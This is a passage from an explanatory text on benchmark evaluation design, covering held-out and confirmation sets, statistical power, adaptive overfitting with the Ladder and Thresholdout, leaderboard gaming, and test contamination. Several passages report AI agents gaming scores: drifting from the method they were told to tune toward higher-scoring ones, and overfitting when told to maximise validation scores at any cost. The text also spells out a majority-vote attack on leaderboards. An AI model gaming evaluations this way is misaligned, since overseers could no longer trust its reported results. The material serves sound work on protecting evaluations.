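The confirmation set only does its job if every choice comes before the result. *Preregistration* makes this checkable: the developer or evaluator deposits a dated plan with someone else before the test. A plan for the invented benchmark could contain the following:

- System: the exact model version, prompts and harness settings.
- Metric: the average pass rate across the 12 repositories, with one attempt per bug.
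- Claim: the new system repairs more bugs than last year's system under the same limits.
- Analysis: one difference per repository, and a two-sided test at the 5% level.
- Accidents: a crash counts as a failure. If an item proves faulty, someone who doesn't know which system passed it decides whether to drop it for both.

The plan should include the harness settings because they can affect the score more than the model does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that this model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Anyone who chose the harness after seeing both results could pick the score that suited their claim. Pass marks can be chosen to suit the results in the same way, and Lonkar wants evaluators to fix acceptance limits before they look at test results.

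Shin's protocol goes further than a written plan. A locked program does the scoring, the agent may edit only one file, and a log keeps every attempt, including the failures. The log showed that agents told to tune one method drifted to different methods that scored better. Shin still calls the final test a guardrail rather than proof.

The confirmation set can be used for only one test. If the new system fails, the developer can't adjust it and try again on the same 240 items, because those items would then be guiding development. They can join the holdout set, but the developer needs new ones to confirm the next claim.

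This is one reason to keep a reserve, which can also supply replacements for items that leak or prove faulty. The 160 items in the hypothetical reserve could form a smaller confirmation set but couldn't replace the whole holdout set. Reserve items also become less useful over time, because the repositories are public and new models may train on the fixes.

### What 240 items can confirm

If the correlation within repositories is 0.1, as assumed earlier, the 240 confirmation items carry about as much information as 83 independent ones. The standard error of a 50% score is then 5.5 points, so the 95% range runs from about 39% to 61%. If an evaluator tested two systems on separate sets of this size, the true difference would have to be at least about 22 points to give an 80% chance of detecting it.

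Running both systems on the same items recovers much of the lost precision, because items that both pass or both fail add nothing to the difference. Let $q$ be the share of items that exactly one of the two systems passes, and $\rho_d$ the correlation of the item-by-item differences within a repository. For $n$ items, $m$ from each repository, and a small true difference, the standard error of the difference is approximately

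$$SE_{\text{diff}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{q}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (m-1)\rho_d\bigr)}$$

Suppose $q$ is 0.2 and $\rho_d$ is 0.05. For the 240 confirmation items, 20 from each repository, the standard error is √(0.2/240 × 1.95), or 4.0 points, and the smallest difference the evaluator could reliably detect falls from 22 points to about 11. For the 500 holdout items, it would be about 8 points. Pairing helps less if the systems are erratic. If they disagree on 40% of the items, the smallest reliably detectable difference on the confirmation set rises to about 16 points, and the evaluator should run each item several times.

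Even these figures are slightly optimistic, because 12 repositories are far too few for the usual clustered standard error to be reliable. A simple alternative is to count the repositories in which the new system does better. If there are no ties, it would have to lead in at least 10 of the 12 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Two equally good systems would produce a split of 10–2 or wider, in either direction, about 4% of the time, and a split of 9–3 or wider about 15% of the time.

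This confirmation set therefore cannot confirm a claimed improvement of 3 points, and the evaluator should say so before using it up. A benchmark maker who expects to check small improvements should collect confirmation items from more repositories, with fewer from each. If the 240 bugs came from 48 repositories with five bugs each, the standard error of a single score would be 3.8 points instead of 5.5.

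NitiBench+ shows how precise a paired comparison can be when conditions are good. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 models the same legal questions twice, once with the law in force at the time of the case and once with today's text. On the 428 questions where an amendment had changed the relevant rule, today's text lowered the average score by 0.45 on a ten-point scale, with a 95% range of 0.38 to 0.53. They calculated the range by repeatedly resampling whole clusters of related items, which allows for the overlap between questions. The range is this narrow partly because the comparison pooled 13 models and three answers per question.

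### Three real designs

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) divides 1,865 coding tasks from 41 repositories into three sets with no repository in common. OpenAI recommended this benchmark, then gave up on it in 2026 because of faulty items. ARC Prize divides each of its benchmarks into public, semi-private and private sets. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) gives the counts for ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles, and *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) explains what each set is for. NitiBench+ has a published set, an unpublished set and a reserve.

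| Set | Items | Use | Nearest equivalent here |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, public | 731 | Open to all, with its own leaderboard | Development |
| SWE-Bench Pro, commercial | 276 | Private code from start-ups, published scores | Holdout |
| SWE-Bench Pro, held-out | 858 | Kept for later checks for overfitting | Confirmation or reserve |
| ARC-AGI-2, public | 1,000 training, 120 evaluation | Training and practice | Development |
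| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 120 | Models on outside servers, interim competition scores | Holdout |
| ARC-AGI-2, private | 120 | Final competition scores, offline | Confirmation |
| ARC-AGI-3, public | 25 | Demonstration only | Development |
| ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | 55 | Models on outside servers | Holdout |
| ARC-AGI-3, private | 55 | Competition | Confirmation |
| NitiBench+, validation | 498 | Open to all | Development |
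| NitiBench+, test | 500 | Leaderboard that the makers run themselves | Holdout |
| NitiBench+, reserve | 672 | Replaces the test set if it leaks | Reserve |

The sizes of the SWE-Bench Pro sets are a misleading guide to how much information each set provides. The 731 public tasks come from 11 repositories, the 858 held-out tasks from 12 and the 276 commercial tasks from 18. If the tasks were spread evenly across repositories and the correlation within repositories were 0.1, the commercial set would provide the most information despite being the smallest. It would be equivalent to about 113 independent tasks, compared with about 107 for the held-out set and 97 for the public set.

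Scale AI reports that two leading models scored about 23% on the public set but 17.8% and 14.9% on the commercial set, and considers the commercial scores a better measure of generalization. But the commercial scores may be lower because start-ups' private code is harder to work on than open-source code. Deng and colleagues chose the held-out tasks to resemble the public ones, so a drop from the public set to the held-out set would be much better evidence of overfitting.

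NitiBench+ applies this idea by drawing its validation and test sets with the same method. The test set has 29 or 30 items from each of 17 areas of law, and no question appears in both sets. Across 13 models, scores on the two sets differed by 0.05 points on average and by at most 0.16 on the ten-point scale. If a new model does far better on the published items than on the secret ones, it has probably trained on the published ones. This check can't catch a model that learned the underlying court decisions, since that would raise both scores. The reserve is large enough to replace the test set completely, but outside servers have already processed it, because models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI graded answers to all 1,670 items.

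ARC Prize took the opposite approach with ARC-AGI-3 and made the hidden games harder than the public ones and deliberately different. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers can now generate huge numbers of tasks resembling the public ones and train on them. A model could then do well on similar hidden tasks without being able to handle new ones, which is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The drawback is that a lower score on the hidden games doesn't by itself indicate overfitting. Similar sets make more sense for software repair, where the claim is about more bugs of the same kind.

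ARC Prize keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard. To show how little these scores mean, it released a program that gets 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) appropriately describes its near-perfect results on the public games as saturation of the public set only.

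Even ARC Prize's private sets don't strictly meet the "once" rule. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score on the private ARC-AGI-2 evaluation rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Entrants in 2026 could build on methods that had done well in 2025. Creating a new private set each year would avoid this but take more work.

### Whether splitting wastes scarce items

Good items can be expensive. Experienced professionals wrote GDPval's items, and a maker who has paid for such work may not want to release some of it and keep the rest hidden. Splitting also makes scores less precise. In the invented benchmark, a score on all 1,200 items would have a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 3.8 points on the 500 holdout items. But the larger set is only better if nobody has tuned on it, because tuning makes the score too high by an unknown amount.

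The evaluator can also reuse items from the other sets, moving confirmation items to the holdout set after their one use and releasing overused holdout items for development. Developers don't need the most expensive items for practice. ARC-AGI-3 puts only 25 of its 135 games in its public set, and developers can also practise on old benchmarks.

Küpers's plan is a cheaper compromise. It makes all 600 items available to speakers of two closely related Namibian languages that have no public translation benchmark, and it relies on developers to leave the 180 blind ones alone. That may work at first, but Küpers expects that web crawlers will collect the published translations and that these will eventually end up in some model's training data.

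The objection to four-way splits is right for very small benchmarks. With 100 items in total, a score on a 20-item confirmation set would have a standard error of 11 points even if the items were independent. A few public examples and one hidden set that the evaluator rarely scores would be more useful. A buyer who compares three finished products once, with no chance for the sellers to adjust them, can use every item in that comparison.

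## Limiting what repeated scoring reveals about the holdout

A developer can learn about the holdout set without seeing any of its items, because every score reveals some information about it. An overall score on 500 items can take 501 values, so it carries about nine bits (one bit answers one yes-or-no question). A full list of passes and failures would carry up to 500 bits. Although nine bits is little information, a developer who makes changes after each of 50 such scores risks adaptive overfitting.

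### Picking the best of several variants

When a developer keeps the highest-scoring of several variants, its score overstates its true pass rate, as with the eight prompts in the previous section. Suppose a developer scores 20 variants of a repair system on the holdout set and keeps the best one. All 20 have a true pass rate of 50%, and their chance errors are independent, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will score about 54%, although it will pass only 50% of new items. This overstatement, called *selection bias*, grows slowly with the number of variants. It averages 1.54 standard errors for 10 variants, 2.25 for 50 and 2.51 for 100.

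The bias is usually smaller than this because the variants take the same items and so share much of the noise, as in the paired comparisons described earlier. Only the unshared noise helps one variant to win. If any two variants disagree on a share $q$ of the $n$ items, the unshared part of each one's standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{2n}}$$

The 2.2 points of noise above applies when each variant passes a random half of the items, so that any two variants disagree on about half of them. If they disagree on only 20%, the unshared noise falls to 1.4 points, and the best of 20 variants looks about 2.6 points better than it is. The bias also shrinks if one variant really is better than the rest, because part of its lead is then real.

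### Why adaptive choice breaks the usual error bounds

The calculation above assumes that the developer wrote all 20 variants before seeing any scores. So do the standard error bounds. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the chance that a score on $n$ independent items misses the true rate by more than $\varepsilon$. For $k$ variants fixed in advance, one adds up the $k$ chances:

$$\Pr(\text{any of the } k \text{ errors exceeds } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

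With 500 items and 10 variants, all ten scores will be within 7.7 points of their true values at least 95% of the time. As the number of variants $k$ grows, the error grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, where $n$ is the number of items.

A developer who reads each score before writing the next variant breaks the assumption. If the holdout set had contained different bugs, the first score would have been different, and the second variant might have been too. The sum must then cover every variant the developer could have submitted after any possible series of scores. There are 501⁹ (about 2 × 10²⁴) such series before the tenth submission. For 500 items, the same inequality now guarantees only that the errors stay within about 24 points.

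*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows real errors can be large, although they could also be much smaller than the guarantee. On a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, the attacker submits $k$ random lists of answers, keeps those that score better than 50%, and then answers each question by majority vote among the lists kept. Each of these lists is slightly better than chance on these particular questions, and voting combines the small advantages. On 500 questions whose correct answers are coin flips, a rough calculation puts the combined list at 60% after 100 random lists and 71% after 500. Keeping only the best random list would give about 56% and 57%. All of these lists would score 50% on new questions. The attacker's gain grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $n$ is the number of questions, which is far faster than the gain from selecting the best list.

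Something similar can happen to an analyst who isn't trying to cheat. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated this in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, using 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had 10,000 attributes and a label decided by a coin flip. The simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into one classifier. No classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%, but this one scored over 63% on the holdout set.

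Random answers will score poorly on the invented benchmark because random changes to code almost never fix a bug. But a developer might try 40 small changes to a prompt, keep each one that seemed to raise the score, and combine them. This looks like ordinary engineering, but it is much the same procedure as the simulated analyst's.

### Submission limits, rounding and Thresholdout

The obvious remedy is to limit the number of submissions. Kaggle does this and also rounds the scores it publishes. Blum and Hardt report that it usually rounds to five decimal places, which doesn't hinder the attack because the attacker only needs scores accurate to within $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 4.5 points for 500 items. Rounding coarsely enough to interfere with the attack would also hide most real improvements.

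A submission limit works better, but it also restricts developers who would have done no harm. Thresholdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015, instead restricts how often the evaluator reveals anything new. It needs a training set that the developer can use freely, a holdout set, a threshold $T$ and a budget $B$. For each system that the developer submits, the evaluator's program does the following:

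1. It computes the system's average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two averages differ by less than $T$, give or take some random noise, it returns the training average. The developer learns only that the training score is about right.
3. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average with random noise added, and reduces $B$ by one.
4. When $B$ runs out, it stops answering.

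The noise comes from *differential privacy*, a technique for publishing statistics about people without revealing much about any one person. A method of answering questions about a dataset is differentially private if changing one record barely changes the probability of any answer. Dwork and colleagues prove that someone who sees a holdout set only through such answers is unlikely to find a system that scores much better on the holdout set than on new data. In their coin-flip simulation, Thresholdout with a 4-point threshold prevented the overfitting. When they made 20 of the attributes weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

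The number of holdout items needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, provided that few of them use up the budget. It's still too many for most AI benchmarks. For 100 questions, a budget of 10 and a tolerance of 5 points, the formula gives about 21,500 items, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. (The simulation used less noise than the proof requires.)

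Thresholdout also needs two sets that are equally hard. In the invented benchmark, the development set would have to serve as the training set. The development set covers 15 repositories and the holdout set covers 25, so the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 6 points. A chance difference in difficulty could push the gap between every system's two scores over a 4-point threshold and quickly use up the budget.

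### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for leaderboards, which need an accurate score only for the best system so far. The evaluator first chooses a step size $\eta$ (eta), and then treats each submission as follows:

1. Score the submission without publishing the result.
2. If it beats the last published score by more than $\eta$, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
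3. Otherwise, show the old score again.

If the step is 5 points and the published score is 50%, a submission that scores 54% leaves the published score unchanged, and one that scores 56% raises it to 55%. A developer who makes many tiny changes therefore can't tell which of them helped.

Blum and Hardt measure *leaderboard error*, the largest gap at any point between the published score and the true performance of the best system submitted so far. For a well-chosen step, the Ladder's error after $k$ submissions is at most of the order of

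$$\left(\frac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

whatever strategy the developer uses. (The formal theorem has $\log(kn)$ in place of $\log k$.) On an ordinary leaderboard, the majority-vote attack produces an error of the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the second expression by 10 and the first by only 1.26.

The proof counts possible histories, as in the example with 501⁹ of them:

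1. Every published improvement is worth roughly a full step, and scores can't go above 100%, so there are at most about $1/\eta$ improvements.
2. Anyone who knows when these improvements came and what scores they produced can reconstruct everything the developer saw. Writing that down takes about $(1/\eta)\log(k/\eta)$ bits, so the number of possible histories is about 2 to that power.
3. Each history leads to one particular next submission. Adding up Hoeffding's inequality over all of them gives an error $\varepsilon$ of about $\sqrt{\log k/(\eta n)}$, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic terms.
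4. The step itself adds an error of up to $\eta$. A larger step reduces the first error and increases the second, and the total is smallest when they are about equal. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{\log k/(\eta n)}$ gives $\eta^3 = \log k/n$, and hence the cube root.

The result describes how the error grows. It doesn't help in judging a particular score on a small benchmark, because for 500 items and 100 submissions the expression comes to about 21 points even before any constant is applied. No method can achieve an error below the order of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, even when the developer fixes all the submissions in advance.

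Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the step automatically. It compares each submission with the previous best, item by item, and requires a lead of one standard error of the difference. When they tested it with the majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels, it overstated the attacker's accuracy only slightly, while Kaggle's method overstated it badly. When they rescored 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle photo-rating competition with it, the top ten changed slightly, but not by more than chance could explain.

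*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes how an attacker who already knows the answers to some easy items can use them to keep producing small improvements, so that the Ladder keeps releasing information. This attack biases the original Ladder and works even better against the automatic version. Adding random noise to the comparisons and the published scores largely stops it and improves the error bound to the order of $1/n^{0.4}$, ignoring logarithms. But for a benchmark of 500 items, the amount of noise that worked best in the simulations would hide most real improvements.

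### How much overfitting happens in practice

The attacks show that overfitting to a holdout is possible. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined whether it usually happens in practice, using 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. The study compared entrants' scores on the public leaderboard, which is visible during a competition, with their final scores on the private one. Overfitting would make the final scores lower.

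In most competitions the two scores nearly matched, even with as many as 35,000 submissions. The researchers looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. Five of these had larger gaps, but each had either a very small test set or a flawed split. One had about 4,000 items from only seven people, the same problem as having many bugs from few repositories. In some competitions, the top tenth of submissions showed signs of mild overfitting, typically less than one percentage point. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, and question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes results more reliable.

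The competitions can't settle that question, because Kaggle limited how often entrants could submit and based prizes on the private leaderboard, which gave entrants a reason not to overfit. The suggested minimum of 10,000 examples is also 20 times the size of the invented holdout set.

Researchers had reused the image-recognition benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10 for almost a decade without such limits. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports that accuracy on the newly collected images described earlier was 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10, but the models' rankings were almost unchanged.

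Such a drop could come from chance, overfitting to the old images, or a difference between the old and new images. Chance could account for only about a point, given 10,000 new ImageNet images. If overfitting were the main reason, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had the longest history of test results to build on, but they lost less. Each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one, and for ImageNet the figure was 1.1. Recht and colleagues also recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of the new images. The drop probably occurred because the new images were harder.

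Several explanations have been proposed for why there was so little overfitting:

- **Similar models.** *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) finds that image classifiers make much the same predictions. Their errors are therefore largely shared, and picking the best of 1,000 similar models produces less bias than picking the best of 1,000 unrelated ones. The study leaves open whether this holds outside image classification.
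- **Inattention to small differences.** Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. This is plausible, but it can't apply to a developer who studies every change in the score.
- **Simple strategies.** Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, argue that successful methods have short descriptions. If a few words are enough to specify a method, few methods are possible, and the same counting argument limits how closely any of them can fit a particular test set.

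The third explanation has the most direct experimental support. Bertran and colleagues had AI agents search for good models on eight machine-learning tasks, using scores on a validation set (here called a holdout set). Another agent summarised each winning method in a short prompt. A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the result from the prompt and the training data alone. Prompts of 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) largely preserved performance. One language-model recipe with about 30 non-standard choices still performed well when its prompt was cut to 16 tokens, but did worse at 8. The agents also searched just as well when the only feedback was whether a model had beaten the previous best.

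The result was different when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score no matter what. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. Fresh agents couldn't reproduce these gains from short prompts. Ordinary searching therefore seems fairly safe on large sets (the smallest validation sets in these experiments had 5,000 examples), but relying on this would be unwise when someone has a strong reason to raise the score.

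### When companies test many variants

Companies that sell AI models have a strong reason to exploit repeated scoring. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and these votes determine each model's rating. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many unreleased variants there and published only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

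Two identical copies of one Cohere model, submitted to measure the effect, were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the identical copies' error ranges overlapped, so the gap between them was ordinary noise.

That is correct, but selection bias requires only ordinary noise. Each copy's rating had a standard error of about 11 points, so on average the better of two identical copies would look about 6 points too good, and the best of 27 would look more than 20 points too good. Testing on the same items wouldn't reduce this bias much, because each variant on the Arena gets its own prompts and voters, so most of the noise is unshared.

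The size of the effect is also disputed. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. Arena objected that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary, and estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Arena's estimate is plausible for that many votes, since more votes mean less noise. The simulated gains also come partly from real differences between variants, and choosing a variant that users truly prefer isn't a statistical error.

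Arena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes come in. Votes cast after the company has chosen its variant did not influence the choice, so they serve as a confirmation set. Under the current policy, set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies may still test several variants before release. If they do, the model's score is preliminary until enough votes arrive after release. This is a reasonable correction, though the preliminary score is the one people see at launch.

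Collecting new votes doesn't correct for a model built specifically to please Arena users. In April 2025, the operators said that Meta's Llama 4 entry had been "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Companies also receive users' prompts when their models take part. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while less than a third had gone to 83 models with downloadable weights combined.

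They then trained three versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts taken from the Arena, the version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a standard model, and the version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena pointed out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain in real votes. The experiment still shows that a model can improve a lot on one kind of prompt without becoming more capable in general.

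### When automated agents do the searching

An AI research agent can try hundreds of variants without tiring, so it might overfit more than people do. Earlier studies of agents that build machine-learning models found that results on unseen data got worse when the search went on too long, and attributed this to overfitting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on 30 Kaggle competitions.

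Researchers first reproduced the problem by letting agents divide the data and report their own scores. Results peaked early and then declined. The researchers then had a program split the available data once, with 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final model. The program scored every candidate in a separate environment and showed the agents only their scores on the search data. With this change, results kept improving for the full 72 hours. The new procedure increased the share of human competitors an agent would have beaten, by 13.0 percentage points after 24 hours and by 18.4 after 72.

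Choosing the final model by its search score and choosing it on the unseen 10% gave only marginally different results. If the agents had been overfitting to the search data, choosing by search score should have worked much worse. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation. When each candidate has its own random split, one can win because its split was easy, and a bug in its scoring code can give it a perfect result. With a fixed split, all candidates share much of the noise, which reduces selection bias.

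The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the fixed split and how much from taking the scoring away from the agents. The researchers warn that true overfitting could still appear when agents have more computing power. Bertran and colleagues told agents to exploit the validation data, and the two sets of results together suggest that access and instructions matter more than whether a person or a program does the searching. An evaluator should therefore count an agent's submissions the same way as a person's and prevent the agent from accessing the scoring.

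### A workable query budget

To set a budget for the invented benchmark, the evaluator can start with how much selection bias they are willing to accept. The table assumes that all variants are equally good, that any two disagree on 20% of the items, and that the differences have a correlation of 0.05 within repositories, as in the previous section. The unshared noise is then about 2.0 points for 500 items. The last column is for a benchmark ten times as large, also with 20 items from each repository.

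| Variants scored | Expected overstatement of the best, 500 items (points) | Same, 5,000 items (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

These figures cover selection only. Adaptive tuning can add to them, so the evaluator should also limit what each answer reveals. The one-bit version of the Ladder used by Bertran and colleagues suits this purpose, because it tells the developer only whether a submission beat the previous best. For at most $T$ submissions and $K$ improvements, the score at the $j$-th improvement is within

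$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}, \qquad N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

of the true rate. $N_j$ counts the possible histories, and the $\delta_j$ are the accepted chances of error, which add up to 5% here. With 5,000 independent items, 50 submissions and at most 7 improvements, the margin rises from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. With 500 independent items, 10 submissions and at most 3 improvements, it rises from 6.9 to 9.1 points. That is much better than the 24 points for ten full scores, but still too wide to support a claim about a small improvement. Bugs from the same repository aren't independent, which makes the true margin wider still.

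The evaluator of the invented benchmark could therefore adopt these rules:

- Each developer gets 10 submissions a year. All of its teams, partner companies and automated agents draw on the same 10.
- Every variant that receives feedback counts, including those that the developer never releases. A run that fails because of a fault in the harness doesn't count.
- During development, the answer is only "improved" or "not improved". A submission must beat the previous best by 3 points, which is about one standard error of the difference. An equally good variant would do so by luck about one time in seven.
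- After three improvements, the developer gets no more feedback that year, even if it has submissions left.
- The evaluator publishes one score per released system, along with the number of variants that the developer submitted. Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every variant's score. For a small hidden set, publishing the number is safer, because each extra score gives all developers more information about the items.
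- After two years, when a developer may have used 20 submissions and the expected overstatement has reached 3.7 points, the evaluator stops using the set for new scores.

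## Keeping test items secret and detecting leaks

A limit on submissions protects a holdout set only while its items stay secret. If a system has trained on the items, even its first score will be too high.

The maker of the invented benchmark can't keep the bug reports and their fixes secret, because they were on the web before the benchmark existed. The maker can hide only which bugs are in the holdout set, how the instructions describe them, and which tests a repair has to pass.

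### How items escape

The simplest way for test items to leak is for someone to post them or their answers online, where a web crawler collects the page and the text ends up in a training set. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such copies in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. They found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers had been reporting the model's ZebraLogic score, and have since corrected the mistake.

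A training set can also contain a test item in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example a *semantic duplicate* if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. They searched all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of the much larger collection of text from its initial training. A program picked out the examples closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the items in CodeForces (competition programming problems) and for every item in MBPP (short Python exercises). Developers usually filter test items out of training data by looking for matching text, but none of the filters in the study removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

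Many of these duplicates probably arose independently of the benchmark. One MBPP item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a standard exercise for beginners. Secrecy can't prevent this overlap. Other calendar programs have surely shown meetings an hour late too, and a forum post about one of them could teach a model to fix the calendar bug. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) also lists solution fragments, discussion threads and synthetic data as material that can survive filtering.

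Testing a hosted model sends every prompt to the company that runs it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that the company receives the prompts as plain text. A coding agent sends much more than the bug report, because each step also includes code it has read and the results of its commands. An evaluator who uses a hosted model as the grader may also send the correct answers.

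A system with web access can also look up answers during the test, for example by searching for a phrase from the bug report and finding the maintainers' fix. The invented benchmark allows no internet access, but a benchmark of web research has to allow it.

Items can also leak through people, since writers, reviewers and graders all see them. MLCommons, an industry group that produces benchmarks, imposed strict non-disclosure terms on the suppliers who wrote prompts for AILuminate, its set of safety tests. It didn't share the prompts widely even within its own working groups. The maker of the invented benchmark could also give each contractor only a few repositories, so that one careless upload wouldn't expose the whole set.

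Published results can also leak test items. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) introduces a set of electrical-engineering tasks and reports only overall results for the hidden ones, because an agent's answer to a single task, or the grader's comments on it, would reveal the solution.

### What each protection assumes

The simplest protection is a *canary string*, a long random string that the maker puts in every file of the benchmark. Developers can search their training data for the string and drop any file that contains it. If a model can later complete the string from its first few characters, its training data probably included one of the files or a page that quoted the string. The maker can also give each contractor and partner a different string, which could show whose copy leaked.

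Every protection relies on somebody's conduct:

| Protection | Whom the maker has to trust | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Canary string | People who copy the items, to keep the string; developers, to filter for it | Paraphrases and partial copies don't contain the string |
| Encrypted files | Everyone with the password, not to post the contents | One person uploads a decrypted copy |
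| No-logging contract | The model's owner, to delete every prompt | An accidental leak that outsiders can't see |
| Neutral host | The host, to guard the items | Developers may refuse to hand over their models |
| Confidential computing | The chip's manufacturer, and whoever checks the software | Unchecked code sends the items out |
| Items generated from a secret seed | Whoever holds the seed | New items closely resemble the public ones |

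Canary strings and encryption mainly prevent accidental leaks and do little to stop a developer who wants the items. Contracts do cover such a developer, and *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that contracts and no-logging rules have long kept outside evaluators' prompts confidential. Isaac, Messing and Lum work at Google, one of the companies bound by such contracts. An evaluator usually cannot check whether a company has kept its promise.

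In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a neutral host for testing AI models. Data owners submit unpublished datasets, each with a task. Developers submit models, and NIST tests them on data that the developers never see. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the agency will protect the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't classified.

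AITE's first three tests all involve images. They cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), human genome data and public emergencies, with 641, 10,000 and 3,000 trials respectively (NIST, *AITE Overview*). At launch, NIST (2026) had results from only one model, though it aims for hundreds of tests in its road map. It's too early to know whether companies will give NIST their most valuable models. NIST posts every submitted system's results with the submitter's name, which makes bad results harder to hide but may also discourage some companies from taking part.

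Trashchenkov generates hidden items instead of storing them. A public program takes each public task and redraws its numbers, such as the loads on a network or the location of a fault, using a secret random seed. It keeps a new case only if a reference program can solve it. Anyone can read the public program, but only someone with the seed can predict the cases. Once the seed becomes public, the evaluator needs a new one. This works when a program can both create and solve the tasks, which would be difficult for realistic software bugs.

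### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

An evaluator who wants to test a proprietary model without showing its owner the test items could ask for a copy of the model. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) for this purpose. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners announced a test of another method, which keeps each side's secrets hidden from the other.

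It relies on a *secure enclave*, a protected environment whose memory the processor encrypts with a key the computer's operator can't read. The processor also signs a hash of the software running in the enclave, and the chip's manufacturer vouches for the signature. This procedure, called *attestation*, lets remote users check what software will handle their data before they send it. The cloud provider would have to collude with the manufacturer to defeat the protection.

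That protects one customer from the cloud provider. A double-blind evaluation also has to protect two customers from each other, although each brings code that it doesn't want to show in full. The design described by Trask and colleagues has seven steps:

1. The model's owner prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the test items and the evaluation code.
2. One of them rents an enclave and starts it. That party can switch the enclave off, but has no other special powers.
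3. Both ask the enclave for a signed hash of its software and check that it matches the software they expect.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each can upload a mock model or benchmark for the other to practise with.
5. Both upload their real code and data. Either may black out parts of its code.
6. Each reads the other's code. A program confirms that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Each side then approves the code or refuses.
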